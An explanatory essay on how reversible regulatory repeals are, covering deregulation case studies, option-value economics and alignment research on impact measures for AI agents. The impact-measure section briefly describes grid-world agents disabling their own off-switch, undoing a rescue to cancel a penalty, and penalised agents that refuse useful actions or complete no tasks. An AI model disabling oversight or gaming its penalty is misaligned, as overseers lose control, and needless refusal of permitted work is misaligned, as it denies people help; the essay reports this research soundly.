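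It is unclear how much of the damage came from deregulation, because building fashions changed in the same years. Many buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses with smooth plaster walls, flat roofs and no eaves to keep rain off the walls. Builders often fixed the plaster sheets to the frame with no gap behind them, so water that got in through a crack could not drain or dry out. Official explanations include several causes. PwC's list begins with "ill-judged regulations", according to another NZ Herald article, and an earlier government inquiry blamed shoddy materials among other things, as reported in the Otago Daily Times article *$11.3b needed to fix leaky homes*.

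Many houses built under the same law had brick or weatherboard walls and wide eaves, and they stayed dry, so looser regulation was not enough on its own to cause leaks. British Columbia, in Canada, did not have New Zealand's 1991 reform, but thousands of apartments there with similar plaster walls and a similar lack of eaves leaked in the 1980s and 1990s. This suggests that New Zealand would have had some leaky homes under its old rules too.

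Deregulation probably did more to make the leaks costly and widespread than to start them. Untreated frames rotted when walls leaked, and weaker checks let builders repeat the same mistake in thousands of houses before anyone stopped it. But researchers cannot determine what share of the $11.3 billion cost was due to deregulation, because no region kept the old rules for comparison. Attributing the full cost to the 1991 Act would overstate the harm, as would ignoring what builders and buyers saved through cheaper and more flexible construction.

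### Airlines, where the old rules never returned

Governments rarely restore a protection unless people regret losing it, so a list of restorations makes repeals look worse than they usually are. American airline deregulation helps balance the list. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes, and the board that had exercised that control closed at the end of 1984.

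Opponents expected airlines to skimp on maintenance and abandon small towns. They also thought competition would bankrupt most carriers, leaving a few large ones free to charge what they liked.

Before Congress deregulated interstate airlines, it had a rare chance to observe an unregulated market, because the board had no power over flights within a single state. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged roughly half as much as interstate airlines did for similar distances, though part of the gap came from good weather and busy routes.

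The gains from airline deregulation have lasted. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the median fare had fallen by almost 40% since 1980 after inflation, though by less on short and lightly traveled routes. Deregulation wasn't the only cause, because fares were already falling before 1978 as jets replaced propeller planes. The rate of fatal accidents also kept falling, but Congress had left the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules in place, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened without them.

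The 1978 Act also set up a subsidy, which still exists, for flights to small towns that might otherwise lose them. Some other fears came partly true. Several large airlines collapsed, and many of their workers lost jobs or part of their pensions. After a series of mergers, four airlines now carry most domestic passengers. Even so, few people want the old fare controls back.

### Rule, system and harm recovery compared

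| | Louisiana helmets | Calgary fluoride | New Zealand building controls | US airline fares and routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection removed | 1999 | 2011 | From 1991 | 1978–1984 |
| First clear sign of harm | The first full year | Two to eight years, depending on which survey one trusts | About ten years | Quick for some workers and towns; the feared fall in safety did not appear |
| Rule recovery | Two months from the final vote | Five months at most from plebiscite to council vote | About two years after the inquiry, in a different form | None |
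| System recovery | About a year, at little cost | More than three and a half years, $28.1 million | Good for new houses, slow for existing ones | None, and little demand for it |
| Residual harm | Deaths and permanent brain injuries | Damaged teeth, and fillings that need replacing | Owners who missed the deadline or could not afford repairs | Lost jobs and pensions at failed airlines |

In the first three cases, the legal step was quick once a majority wanted the protection back. The cases differed in where the protection was physically located. Helmets belong to individual riders, who can start wearing them again right away. Fluoride depends on two treatment plants that a city has to design, build and test. A building rule affects a house only during construction, so restoring the rule doesn't protect houses built while it was repealed.

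How easily a rule can be restored is a poor guide to how much harm its repeal caused. Louisiana restored its rule and its system the fastest and most cheaply, but its losses were the least reversible. New Zealand had the largest bill, but owners could have repaired most of the damage if they had been able to get the money. The rule and system that existed before airline deregulation would be the hardest to restore, since that would take a new law, a new agency and the reorganization of an entire industry. But deregulation lowered fares, so a repeal that is hard to reverse isn't necessarily harmful.

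These cases also make it look too easy to get a rule back, because the first three include only protections that returned. Helmet laws show how often repealed protections stay repealed. By 1975, 48 of the 50 states had helmet laws for all riders (Olsen et al.). By July 2025, IIHS counted 17. Of the seven states that dropped such a law between 1997 and 2012, only Louisiana has restored it.

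## What recoverability is worth in a decision to repeal

Recoverability can't settle a decision by itself, so officials need a way to weigh it against the savings and the likely harm. Economists developed one in the 1970s by asking how much it is worth to delay a decision until the decision-maker knows more.

### Why waiting can pay

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, Claude Henry did so separately that year, and Michael Hanemann restated it in 1989. They wrote about irreversible projects, such as clearing an old forest.

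OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a simplified version. A government can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. It knows what the farmland would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic material. If it does, preserving the forest is worth 320 in total, and if it doesn't, only 60. Waiting one period and then clearing the forest is worth 140 either way. A government that waits to find out can keep the forest if it is worth 320 and clear it otherwise. Clearing it today gives up that choice, and a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out this loss makes clearing look better than it is.

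Waiting has this extra value only when officials are uncertain, expect to learn more, and could not easily reverse their decision.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought a related idea from finance to a wide audience. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks one of their examples, a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now and, from the next period on, will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of 600, so the ordinary test favors building. But waiting one period and building only if the price goes up has an expected profit of 773.

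### A repeal in two periods

The same reasoning applies to repeals. Suppose a rule costs companies 4 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that people would suffer harm worth 10 per period without the rule, and a 70% chance that they would suffer none. After the first period everyone learns which is true, even if the rule is still in force. Future amounts count as much as present ones, and the baseline, keeping the rule for both periods, is worth 0.

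An ordinary analysis would approve the repeal, which saves 8 and causes expected harm of 6 (30% of 20), for a net gain of 2. But officials could also keep the rule for one period and repeal it only if it proves unnecessary. They would then have a 70% chance of saving 4, for an expected gain of 2.8.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
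| Repeal now, when nothing can stop the harm afterwards | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 |
| Wait, and repeal only if there is no harm | 0 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Repeal now, and restore the rule if there is harm, which ends it | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 3.8 |

Officials should wait if the harm would continue whatever they did later. If restoring the rule would end the harm at once, they should repeal now, because they save 4 in the first period and can correct a mistake before the second.

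Most repeals fall between these extremes. Let r be the share of second-period harm that restoring the rule prevents. If the repeal proves harmful, leaving the rule out saves 4 but causes harm of 10, a net loss of 6. Restoring it leaves harm of 10 × (1 − r). Restoration is therefore worthwhile when r is above 0.4, and repealing now is then worth

3.8 − 3 × (1 − r) = 0.8 + 3r

This exceeds the 2.8 from waiting only when r is more than two thirds. If r is between 0.4 and two thirds, officials who repealed the rule and found harm would be right to restore it, but they should not have repealed it. Repeal may therefore be the wrong choice even when an official sincerely promises to restore the rule if it causes harm.

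Delay alone can bring r below two thirds. Suppose each period lasts ten years and the harm occurs evenly over time. If officials need four years to restore the rule, which was the average for new rules in the GAO's 2009 study, r can't be higher than 0.6, even if every company complies the day it returns.

People also mean more by recovery than r covers. It leaves out the harm of the first period, which has already happened by the time anyone learns about it. Even when r is 1, the repeal has a 30% chance of doing harm worth 10. In the total of 3.8, companies' savings offset that harm as though money could make up for it, but under Sunstein's second meaning of irreversibility, money can't always do so.

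The threshold also assumes that restoring the rule costs no more than keeping it would have. If restoration costs an extra c, because companies have to buy filters again or rehire trained staff, r has to exceed two thirds plus c/10. Once c is above 3.3, waiting is better even if restoration would stop all the harm.

Restoration may also fail for legal or political reasons. Suppose r is 1, but the rule comes back after a harmful repeal only with probability g. Repealing now is then worth 2 + 1.8g, which is better than waiting only if g is more than 44%. If a court has ruled that the agency never had the power to issue the rule, g may be close to zero. The decision is then much like one about permanent harm, even if every filter is still in place.

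Recoverability matters most when the probability of harm is in a middle range. In this example, an ordinary cost-benefit test approves repeal whenever that probability is below 40%. If r is 0.4 or less, officials should repeal now only when the probability is below 25%. This limit rises to 33% when r is 0.8 and 40% when r is 1, so the ordinary test is correct when the harm is fully recoverable. Below 25% or above 40%, the choice between repealing now and waiting is the same for every r, so an AI advisor would gain little by estimating r precisely.

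### Several figures with nearly the same name

Economists use "option value" for different quantities, two of which are 1.8 and 0.8 in the repeal example. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains how these quantities are related.

Quasi-option value is the older concept, from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann. It measures what new information is worth to officials who have already decided to wait. Waiting is worth 2.8 if they will learn the truth, but only 4 − 3 = 1 if they will learn nothing, because their best option is then to repeal anyway in the second period. The quasi-option value is the difference, 1.8.

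The Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much officials gain from being allowed to wait. If they can wait, their best choice is worth 2.8. If they had to repeal now or never, their best choice would be to repeal now, which is worth 2, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.8.

The two figures differ because the quasi-option value compares waiting and learning more with waiting and learning nothing, while the Dixit-Pindyck value compares waiting and learning more with the best decision officials could make today. If the probability of harm were 40% instead of 30%, both values would be 2.4, because repealing without the new information would break even in either period.

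Traeger shows that the quasi-option value of 1.8 is only part of what repeal's net gain of 2 must exceed. The analyst also has to count the value of being able to repeal later without learning anything, which is 1 in this case, so the correct comparison is 2 against 2.8. The names of these values can lead to a serious mistake, because an analyst who has heard that repeal must be worth more than its option value might compare 2 with only 1.8 and wrongly recommend repealing now. Subtracting the Dixit-Pindyck value from the net gain leads to the same mistake, because 2 − 0.8 is still positive. Traeger's simpler rule for that value is that officials should wait if it is above zero.

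The OECD defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting rather than making the better of the two immediate commitments, which is 0.8 here. It notes that other analyses use the gain from waiting rather than preserving forever, which would be 2.8. An AI advisor that reported "the option value" of waiting could therefore mean 0.8, 1.8 or 2.8.

It would be safer to report what each course of action is worth and leave out a separate option value. The OECD quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who call the separate calculation redundant because someone who has worked out the best sequence of decisions already knows what to do.

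There is little evidence on how large these values are for real policies. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests found that the option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for committing immediately, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. We can't infer much about repeals from either result, but the Costa Rican study is a reason for advisors not to build an elaborate option model on a poor estimate of the harm.

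### What officials learn while the rule stays in force

All these results assume that officials learn the truth during the first period whether or not they repeal the rule. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* states this assumption and notes that earlier papers made it too. The assumption is reasonable if the question is whether a chemical causes cancer, because scientists can study animals, or workers in a country without the rule. It is much less reasonable if the question is whether companies would keep their filters on voluntarily, because nobody can observe that while the rule requires the filters.

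If only a repeal can reveal the harm, officials who wait will know no more in the second period than they do now, so waiting is worth 1. Repealing now is worth 2 even if the harm is permanent, and 3.8 if restoring the rule ends the harm. Officials should therefore repeal immediately, rather than postpone as in the earlier case.

In intermediate cases, keeping the rule gives officials a probability k of learning the truth anyway. Waiting is then worth 1 + 1.8k, which is more than the value of a repeal whose harm would be permanent only if k is above 56%. Anyone who argues for waiting should therefore be able to name the study that will settle the question and say when its results are due.

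Sometimes officials will learn nothing in time from either choice. If the harm is a cancer that takes 40 years to appear, they may learn no more from the first ten years of a repeal than from keeping the rule. Repealing now is then worth 2 and waiting is worth 1, whatever r is, because nobody will know that there is anything to restore. A long latency can favor repeal in this calculation only because the harm is assumed to be the same size as before. If cases build up unseen for decades, the expected harm is larger than 6, and the repeal may fail the ordinary test even without counting the value of waiting.

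When only a repeal can reveal the harm, officials can limit the damage by repealing the rule in one area first. Suppose they do so in a tenth of the country, the harm there is permanent, and the result shows what would happen elsewhere. The pilot is worth 2.72, compared with 2 for a national repeal and 1 for waiting. In general, a pilot covering a share f of the country is worth

2.8 + f × (3r − 2)

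when r is at least 0.4. If r is below two thirds, a smaller pilot is better. If r is above two thirds, a larger one is better, and officials may as well repeal the rule everywhere.

This formula overstates the value of small pilots because it assumes that a pilot of any size reveals the truth. In the earlier calculation of detection time, 100 extra cases a year against a background of 10,000 took four years to reach two standard deviations. A pilot covering a tenth of the population would have 10 extra cases a year against 1,000 and would take 40 years to reach the same threshold. A small pilot is therefore most useful when harm is common and quick to appear, or when officials can measure something that comes before it, such as whether filters are running. Pilots also raise a question of fairness, because the people in the pilot area bear the risk while everyone else gets the information.

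### When the chance to switch makes a gamble worthwhile

The possibility of learning can be a reason to wait, but it can also be a reason to try something uncertain if officials can abandon it later. Molk and Rowell compare being able to abandon it with holding a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. Someone who owns a share and a put option on it gains if the share price rises and can limit the loss if it falls.

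In their example, a regulator can choose a variable policy that has an even chance of producing benefits of $500 million or nothing, or a sure policy that produces $300 million. The variable policy has an average benefit of $250 million, so it seems worse. But suppose the regulator can switch to the sure policy after a failure, at a cost of q. The variable policy then produces $500 million half the time and $300 million minus q the other half, for an average of

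$400 million − 0.5q

This is more than $300 million unless q is over $200 million. The right to switch adds $150 million − 0.5q to the variable policy's value.

When a repeal is the variable policy and the existing rule is the sure one, q has to cover much more than the cost of writing the rule again. Molk and Rowell include the effectiveness lost by trying the variable policy first. For a protective rule, that loss means the people harmed before the switch back and any harmed afterward because the system is slow to recover. An agency that counts only its own staff time would set q far too low and find almost every repeal worth trying.

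Lee applies the same logic to new rules in *The Stochastic Nature of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Lee first argued in a 2013 article that when an agency estimates a rule's value, it should count the possibility of repealing or revising it if it turns out badly. A sunset clause, which makes a rule expire unless the agency renews it, adds to this value, and Lee thinks courts should defer more to rules that have one.

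In the two-period example, suppose the rule doesn't exist yet and the harm will be permanent if it starts. Adopting the rule for both periods costs 8 and prevents expected harm of 6, so it fails the ordinary test by 2. But if officials will learn after one period whether the rule is necessary, and repeal it if it isn't, its expected cost falls to 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2. It still prevents expected harm of 6, so the possibility of repeal makes the rule worth adopting, by a margin of 0.8.

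That result depends on the later government repealing the rule *because* it has proved unnecessary. If the next government decides by coin toss whether to repeal it, regardless of the evidence, adopting the rule is worth −1.5. Political swings between parties make rules easy to remove, but they create no option value unless evidence affects when rules are removed. Similarly, being able to restore a repealed rule creates option value only if evidence affects when it is restored.

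*Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, differs in emphasis from Lee on how easily rules can be removed. Under Lee's argument, new rules are more attractive if agencies can revise them. The Center regards irreversibility as a structural feature of regulation, and cites a 2017 estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations had never been updated. If agencies seldom revise their rules, the right to do so is worth less than Lee's formula suggests. But the Deloitte figure doesn't show how many of those rules needed changing, and a plan to revise or remove 702 rules makes regulation look less permanent than it did in 2017.

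Option reasoning also favors uncertain policies, which should make officials uneasy. A put option becomes more valuable as the asset's price becomes more volatile, and Lee accepts the parallel for policy. By this reasoning, if two reversible policies have the same average result, the agency should prefer the more uncertain one, because it can keep a good outcome and abandon a bad one. Molk and Rowell give similar advice but say that concerns such as fairness may rule it out. Those concerns probably should rule it out for many protective rules. Companies keep the savings if a risky repeal turns out well, but if it turns out badly, restoring the rule doesn't undo the harm to neighbors who have already breathed the smoke.

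Molk and Rowell also consider the objection that flexible rules discourage long-term investment. They reply that an agency can count the lost investment among the drawbacks of flexibility, and they accept that the drawbacks will sometimes outweigh the benefits.

### Sunk costs against lasting damage

Pindyck has pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of permanence. The sunk cost of compliance is a reason to wait before imposing a rule, but the risk of permanent damage is a reason to impose it early. The OECD makes the same point about climate change. Which reason is stronger depends on the amounts involved.

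In the filter example, the case for repeal weakened once companies had paid for their equipment. The next table quantifies that effect using the two-period example, with permanent harm and a total cost of 8. It varies only the timing of the companies' payments, and counts gains and losses from the date of the decision.

| When companies pay the 8 | Repeal now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in each period | 2 | 2.8 |
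| All at the start of the first period | 2 | 0 |
| All before the decision | −6 | 0 |

In the second row, companies are about to buy equipment that will last for both periods. If officials wait, the companies spend the 8, and a repeal after the first period saves nothing. Repealing now is better, even though the harm is permanent, because the companies could not recover the money they would spend if the rule stayed. In the third row, companies bought the equipment years ago and it costs nothing to run, so a repeal now saves nothing and causes expected harm of 6.

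The science, the size of the harm and the total cost are the same in all three rows. An AI advisor that knows only the text of a rule and the agency's original cost estimate can't tell which row applies. It also needs to know how much companies have already spent and how much they would still have to pay to run and replace their equipment.

Sunk costs also weaken Lee's argument for adopting uncertain rules, because a later repeal saves companies only the money they have not yet spent. In the example of a new rule, which passed by 0.8, suppose companies must commit part of the second period's cost of 4 in advance. If they must commit more than two sevenths of that cost, about 1.1, the rule fails again, even though a later government could still repeal it at any time.

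Postponing a rule's compliance date saves companies from buying equipment that may prove useless, but it leaves people without the rule's protection during the delay. If their exposure does permanent damage, the postponement causes the same harm in the first period as a repeal.

### What US guidance now asks

Circular A-4, issued in 2003, is the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis of regulations. It applies to major repeals as well as new rules. The Biden administration replaced it with a longer version in November 2023, but an executive order of January 31, 2025, required the budget office to revoke that version and reinstate the old one. Cordes (2026) confirms in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the 2003 version was the guiding document again in February 2026.

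The 2003 circular has a short passage on real options, economists' name for option value in practical decisions. If waiting will reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, the circular tells agencies to count the lost chance to wait as a cost of acting immediately. It also tells them to consider any harm to health, safety or the environment from the delay. Its example of an irreversible cost is a sunk investment, so the passage mostly helps someone who wants to delay a new rule. But by the same logic, an agency that repeals a rule immediately should count the lost chance to wait as a cost of the repeal.

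In 2023, while the 2003 version was still in force, Lee complained that the circular had no meaningful discussion of how easily an agency could reverse a policy. The complaint is fair because the passage is about when to act and offers no method for estimating what a reversal would take. The draft 2023 revision said more. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, it suggested analyzing a rule as an option in some situations, such as when the rule protects an endangered species, and warned that delay could be especially damaging when a rule guards against irreversible harm. The Center wanted agencies to use options analysis far more widely.

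The change of circular also affects the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. Cordes gives the default rate as 7% a year in the 2003 version and 2% in the final 2023 version. The 2003 version allows lower rates in some cases. If each period in the repeal example lasts ten years and the second period's amounts are discounted by ten years, the recommendation depends on which rate the agency uses.

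| Discount rate | Repeal now, permanent harm | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.82 | 2.30 |
| 3% | 1.74 | 2.08 |
| 7% | 1.51 | 1.42 |

Officials should repeal now if the discount rate is 7%, because the savings come immediately and the benefit of better information comes ten years later, but they should wait if the rate is 2% or 3%. An AI advisor could reach either answer from the same facts about the rule by choosing a different discount rate, so it should show the result at more than one.

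Newer instructions are meant to make repeals last. *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, from OIRA, the part of the budget office that reviews regulations, encourages agencies to build "a strong regulatory record" as one step toward "long-lasting and successful deregulation". Such a record makes a repeal harder to reverse, whether the repeal was right or wrong.

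## How impact measures score the loss of options

Economists study the value of keeping a choice open. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have written formulas called impact measures to measure the choices that an action closes off. They designed these formulas mainly for simulated robots, but the same formulas can be used to score a repeal.

Researchers developed impact measures because a designer can tell an AI agent what to do but can't list everything it should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to carry a box across a room. If the designer rewards it only for delivering the box quickly, it will break any vase on the shortest path. An impact measure scores how much an action changes what the agent can still achieve, so the designer can discourage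 damage without listing everything the agent might break.

### A penalty for leaving the baseline

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, such as the positions of the agent, the box and the vase. An action is something the agent can do in that state, which usually includes doing nothing. A policy here is a plan that gives the agent an action for every state, not a government policy. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and training is meant to find the policy that yields the most reward.

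Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

An impact measure compares the result of an action with a baseline state. The deviation measure d is how far the current state is from the baseline, and the weight β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which a ban on all irreversible actions would forbid because it requires breaking eggs.

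For a repeal, the task reward would be what companies and their customers save, d would be the options that people lose, and β would be the amount of savings that officials would give up to avoid that loss.

### Three ways to measure what is lost

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it is to get back. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the expected value of γ^N under the best policy

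where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, reachability is just the chance of ever getting to y. If γ is less than 1, a longer route counts for less. Unreachability is then

d = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

Suppose each step is a month and an agency needs 48 months to restore a rule. Without discounting, unreachability is 0 because the agency eventually restores the rule. With γ at 0.99, it is 0.38, so a slow recovery counts as a partial loss.

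Unreachability gives a small permanent loss the same penalty as a large one. An agent that breaks one vase can never return to the baseline, so its penalty is already at the maximum of 1, and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. It looks at every state the agent might want to reach, not only the baseline:

d = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

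The formula measures how much harder each state has become to reach, and ignores states that have become easier to reach. If a box is stuck in a corner, the agent can no longer reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so the stuck box scores worse than one the agent can still move.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of extra reward functions, each of which stands for a different task the agent might have had. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the measure is

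d = the average over reward functions r of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current)|

where V_r is the most reward that the agent could still collect if r were its task. A broken vase lowers V_r for every task that needs the vase. Turner and colleagues also divide the total change by the total reward the agent could attain after doing nothing, so that the units of the rewards don't matter.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off-switch can go on to achieve more, so a measure that counts only losses would not discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making desirable changes. For example, a measure of absolute change would count the cheaper flights after airline deregulation as impact to avoid. Since an AI advisor only recommends, and people act,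 it seems better to use a measure that counts only losses and to list the gains separately as benefits.

### Choosing the baseline

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Under this baseline, every change since then counts as the agent's effect, whatever its cause. In the smokestack example, the population growth and the new research would count as effects of the repeal.

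The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. For a repeal, this is the world today if the rule had stayed in force, which researchers also try to estimate when they count the deaths a repeal has caused. The baseline's weakness is that the agent keeps being penalized for every lasting difference, including the good it was supposed to do. If the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, the vase breaks in the inaction baseline. The agent can therefore collect its reward for saving the vase and then end the penalty by putting it back on the belt so that it breaks, which researchers call offsetting.

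Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the impact measure penalizes an action once, when the agent takes it.

As a result, the formula can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the vase is still whole when the formula scores the action. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had then done nothing, so the formula doesn't penalize any later action. The year 4 review of a slow-acting poison missed the hidden cases in much the same way.

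The remedy is a rollout, which simulates the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state after doing nothing. The agent does nothing more in either simulation. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later step, so their measure misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every step, with less weight on later ones. Either way, a rollout detects only the harm that its model of the world predicts. It would count the hidden cases only if the model included the link between the poison and the disease.

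Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that it is strange to assume the agent does nothing after its action. Under that assumption, jumping always looks dangerous because the agent can't plan its landing. Similarly, a rollout in which officials watch passively for thirty years overstates the harm from a repeal if they would respond, and one in which they restore the rule at the first sign of trouble understates it.

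### Tests in grid worlds

Researchers first tested these choices in grid worlds, tiny simulations where an agent moves one square at a time. Most of the agents were tabular, meaning that they kept a table of values for states and actions instead of using a neural network. These early experiments compare formulas but don't show what AI systems can do today.

Krakovna and colleagues used three worlds to separate the effects of the baseline from those of the deviation measure. In Sushi, a belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, and the agent should walk to its goal without taking the dish. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt and should leave it off. In Box, the agent must push a box out of its way. The shortest path leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Scores are averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds, with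 1 for the best behavior and 0 for the unwanted behavior.

| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility took the dish and scored 0 | All near optimal | All near optimal |
| Vase | All did well | Discounted unreachability and relative reachability put the vase back and scored 0, and every measure of absolute change also put it back | All did well |
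| Box | Unreachability scored 0, the other two were near optimal | Same | Same |

Unreachability failed in Box because even the careful push is irreversible. The agent can move the box back, but then ends up on the wrong side of it. Both paths therefore incur the full penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. In Sushi with the starting-state baseline, unreachability passed only because the penalty had no influence on the agent's choice. The belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1.

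An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. The failures in Sushi and Vase therefore came mostly from the penalties, which gave the agent a reason to do harm it otherwise had little reason to do.

For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of its weight, β, and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. A measure therefore failed only if none of the eight weights worked. Success showed only that a good weight existed, and an agency scoring a real repeal has no hidden score to help find it.

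Turner and colleagues ran similar tests in five worlds. Only the full version of their attainable utility method, with absolute changes, a stepwise baseline and rollouts, passed all five. An agent using relative reachability in its original form failed two, undoing a rescue in one and disabling its off-switch in the other. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed with the same baseline and absolute changes, so the result supports those design choices more than it supports measuring attainable utility. The agents that used rollouts also had perfect models of their worlds, and nobody has a perfect model of an industry.

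Their most surprising finding was that the extra reward functions could be random. They normally used 30, but five were enough to prevent the unwanted behavior in one world. They think this works because very different goals often depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue random goals also tends to stay able to pursue the right one. This is plausible in a small grid, where a stuck box or an early end to the episode affects many goals. It is less plausible for regulation, because a random list of goals might include none that depend on a particular marsh.

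### Future tasks and the open door

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a clearer reason for caring about lost options, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later. Their method pays the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. If the agent would need n steps to complete a task from its current state, and would need m steps from the baseline state, it receives credit of

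γ^max(n, m)

The agent loses credit if it makes the task harder than in the baseline, but gains nothing by making it easier. In worlds without randomness, this scoring creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Their experiments included harder puzzles in which the agent had to collect coins without trapping boxes against walls. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start trapped as many boxes as one without that reward, because collecting a coin had already made return impossible. The future-tasks agent trapped no boxes in the two-box puzzle when it used exact calculations, but the computer ran out of memory with three boxes. An agent that used a small neural network to approximate the calculations could handle three boxes, but it still caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent without any safeguard.

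The paper also describes a weakness of the stepwise baseline that is relevant to repeals. An agent has to leave a house to go to the store. It opens the door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A rollout penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Once the door is open, though, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to go back and close the door.

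An AI advisor with a stepwise baseline would treat a repeal the same way, scoring the expected harm once, on the day of the decision. If officials asked a month later whether to restore the rule, the advisor would compare restoration with leaving things as they are, and so would treat the continuing harm as normal. A measure of absolute change would even penalize restoration for altering what people could achieve. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend calculating the baseline from the beginning, which for a repeal means comparing with a world where the rule had stayed in force.

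That brings back the risk of offsetting. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have based decisions on it. Twenty years after a repeal, an inaction baseline would still favor undoing its effects, even if a town had grown up around the new plant. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent should leave in place the consequences that were the purpose of the task and undo the side effects. By that test, officials could keep the savings from a repeal and still repair the damage. The test doesn't help when the savings and the damage have the same source, as when a company saves money by running its plant without filters.

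### Newer tests and the cost of caution

Recent work has extended the basic formula. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ × (1 − Φ) from the reward, where λ is the weight and Φ is a learned estimate of how reversible an action is, though its agents are still tabular. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility to agents that can't see the whole state by comparing what they believe before and after acting. If an advisor used this method, damage it didn't expect wouldn't change its beliefs, and so wouldn't change its score. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces lost options with the rate of harm compared with a reference action, which is closer to what most people worry about in a repeal.

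Several newer experiments measured how much useful behavior a penalty suppresses. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a grid world from a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one version, the vat stood on the agent's shortest path. An agent without a penalty freed the trapped person 98.7% of the time, but only because it smashed the vat to take the shortcut. With a penalty on lost options, the agent smashed the vat and rescued the person only 0.3% of the time. When the researchers added a term for the trapped person's prospects, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

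The trade-off also appears with language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents did favors for one another that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty cut the rate of harm from favors designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained with penalties but no reward for results completed no tasks in any run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty's weight as losses occur, but its guarantee assumes that the baseline action is safe.

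If officials judged an advisor only by the harm from repeals it recommended, it would have a similar incentive to oppose every repeal. Judging it only by savings would instead encourage it to support them all.

### A wetland in four states

This example applies relative reachability to a repeal, using invented numbers. A rule forbids landowners to drain a wetland, and once they drain it, nobody can restore it. The example has four equally weighted states, and the baseline is state A, where the rule stays in force.

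| State | Rule | Wetland | States people can still reach | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | Intact | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| B | Off | Intact | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| C | Off | Drained | C, D | 0.5 |
| D | On | Drained | C, D | 0.5 |

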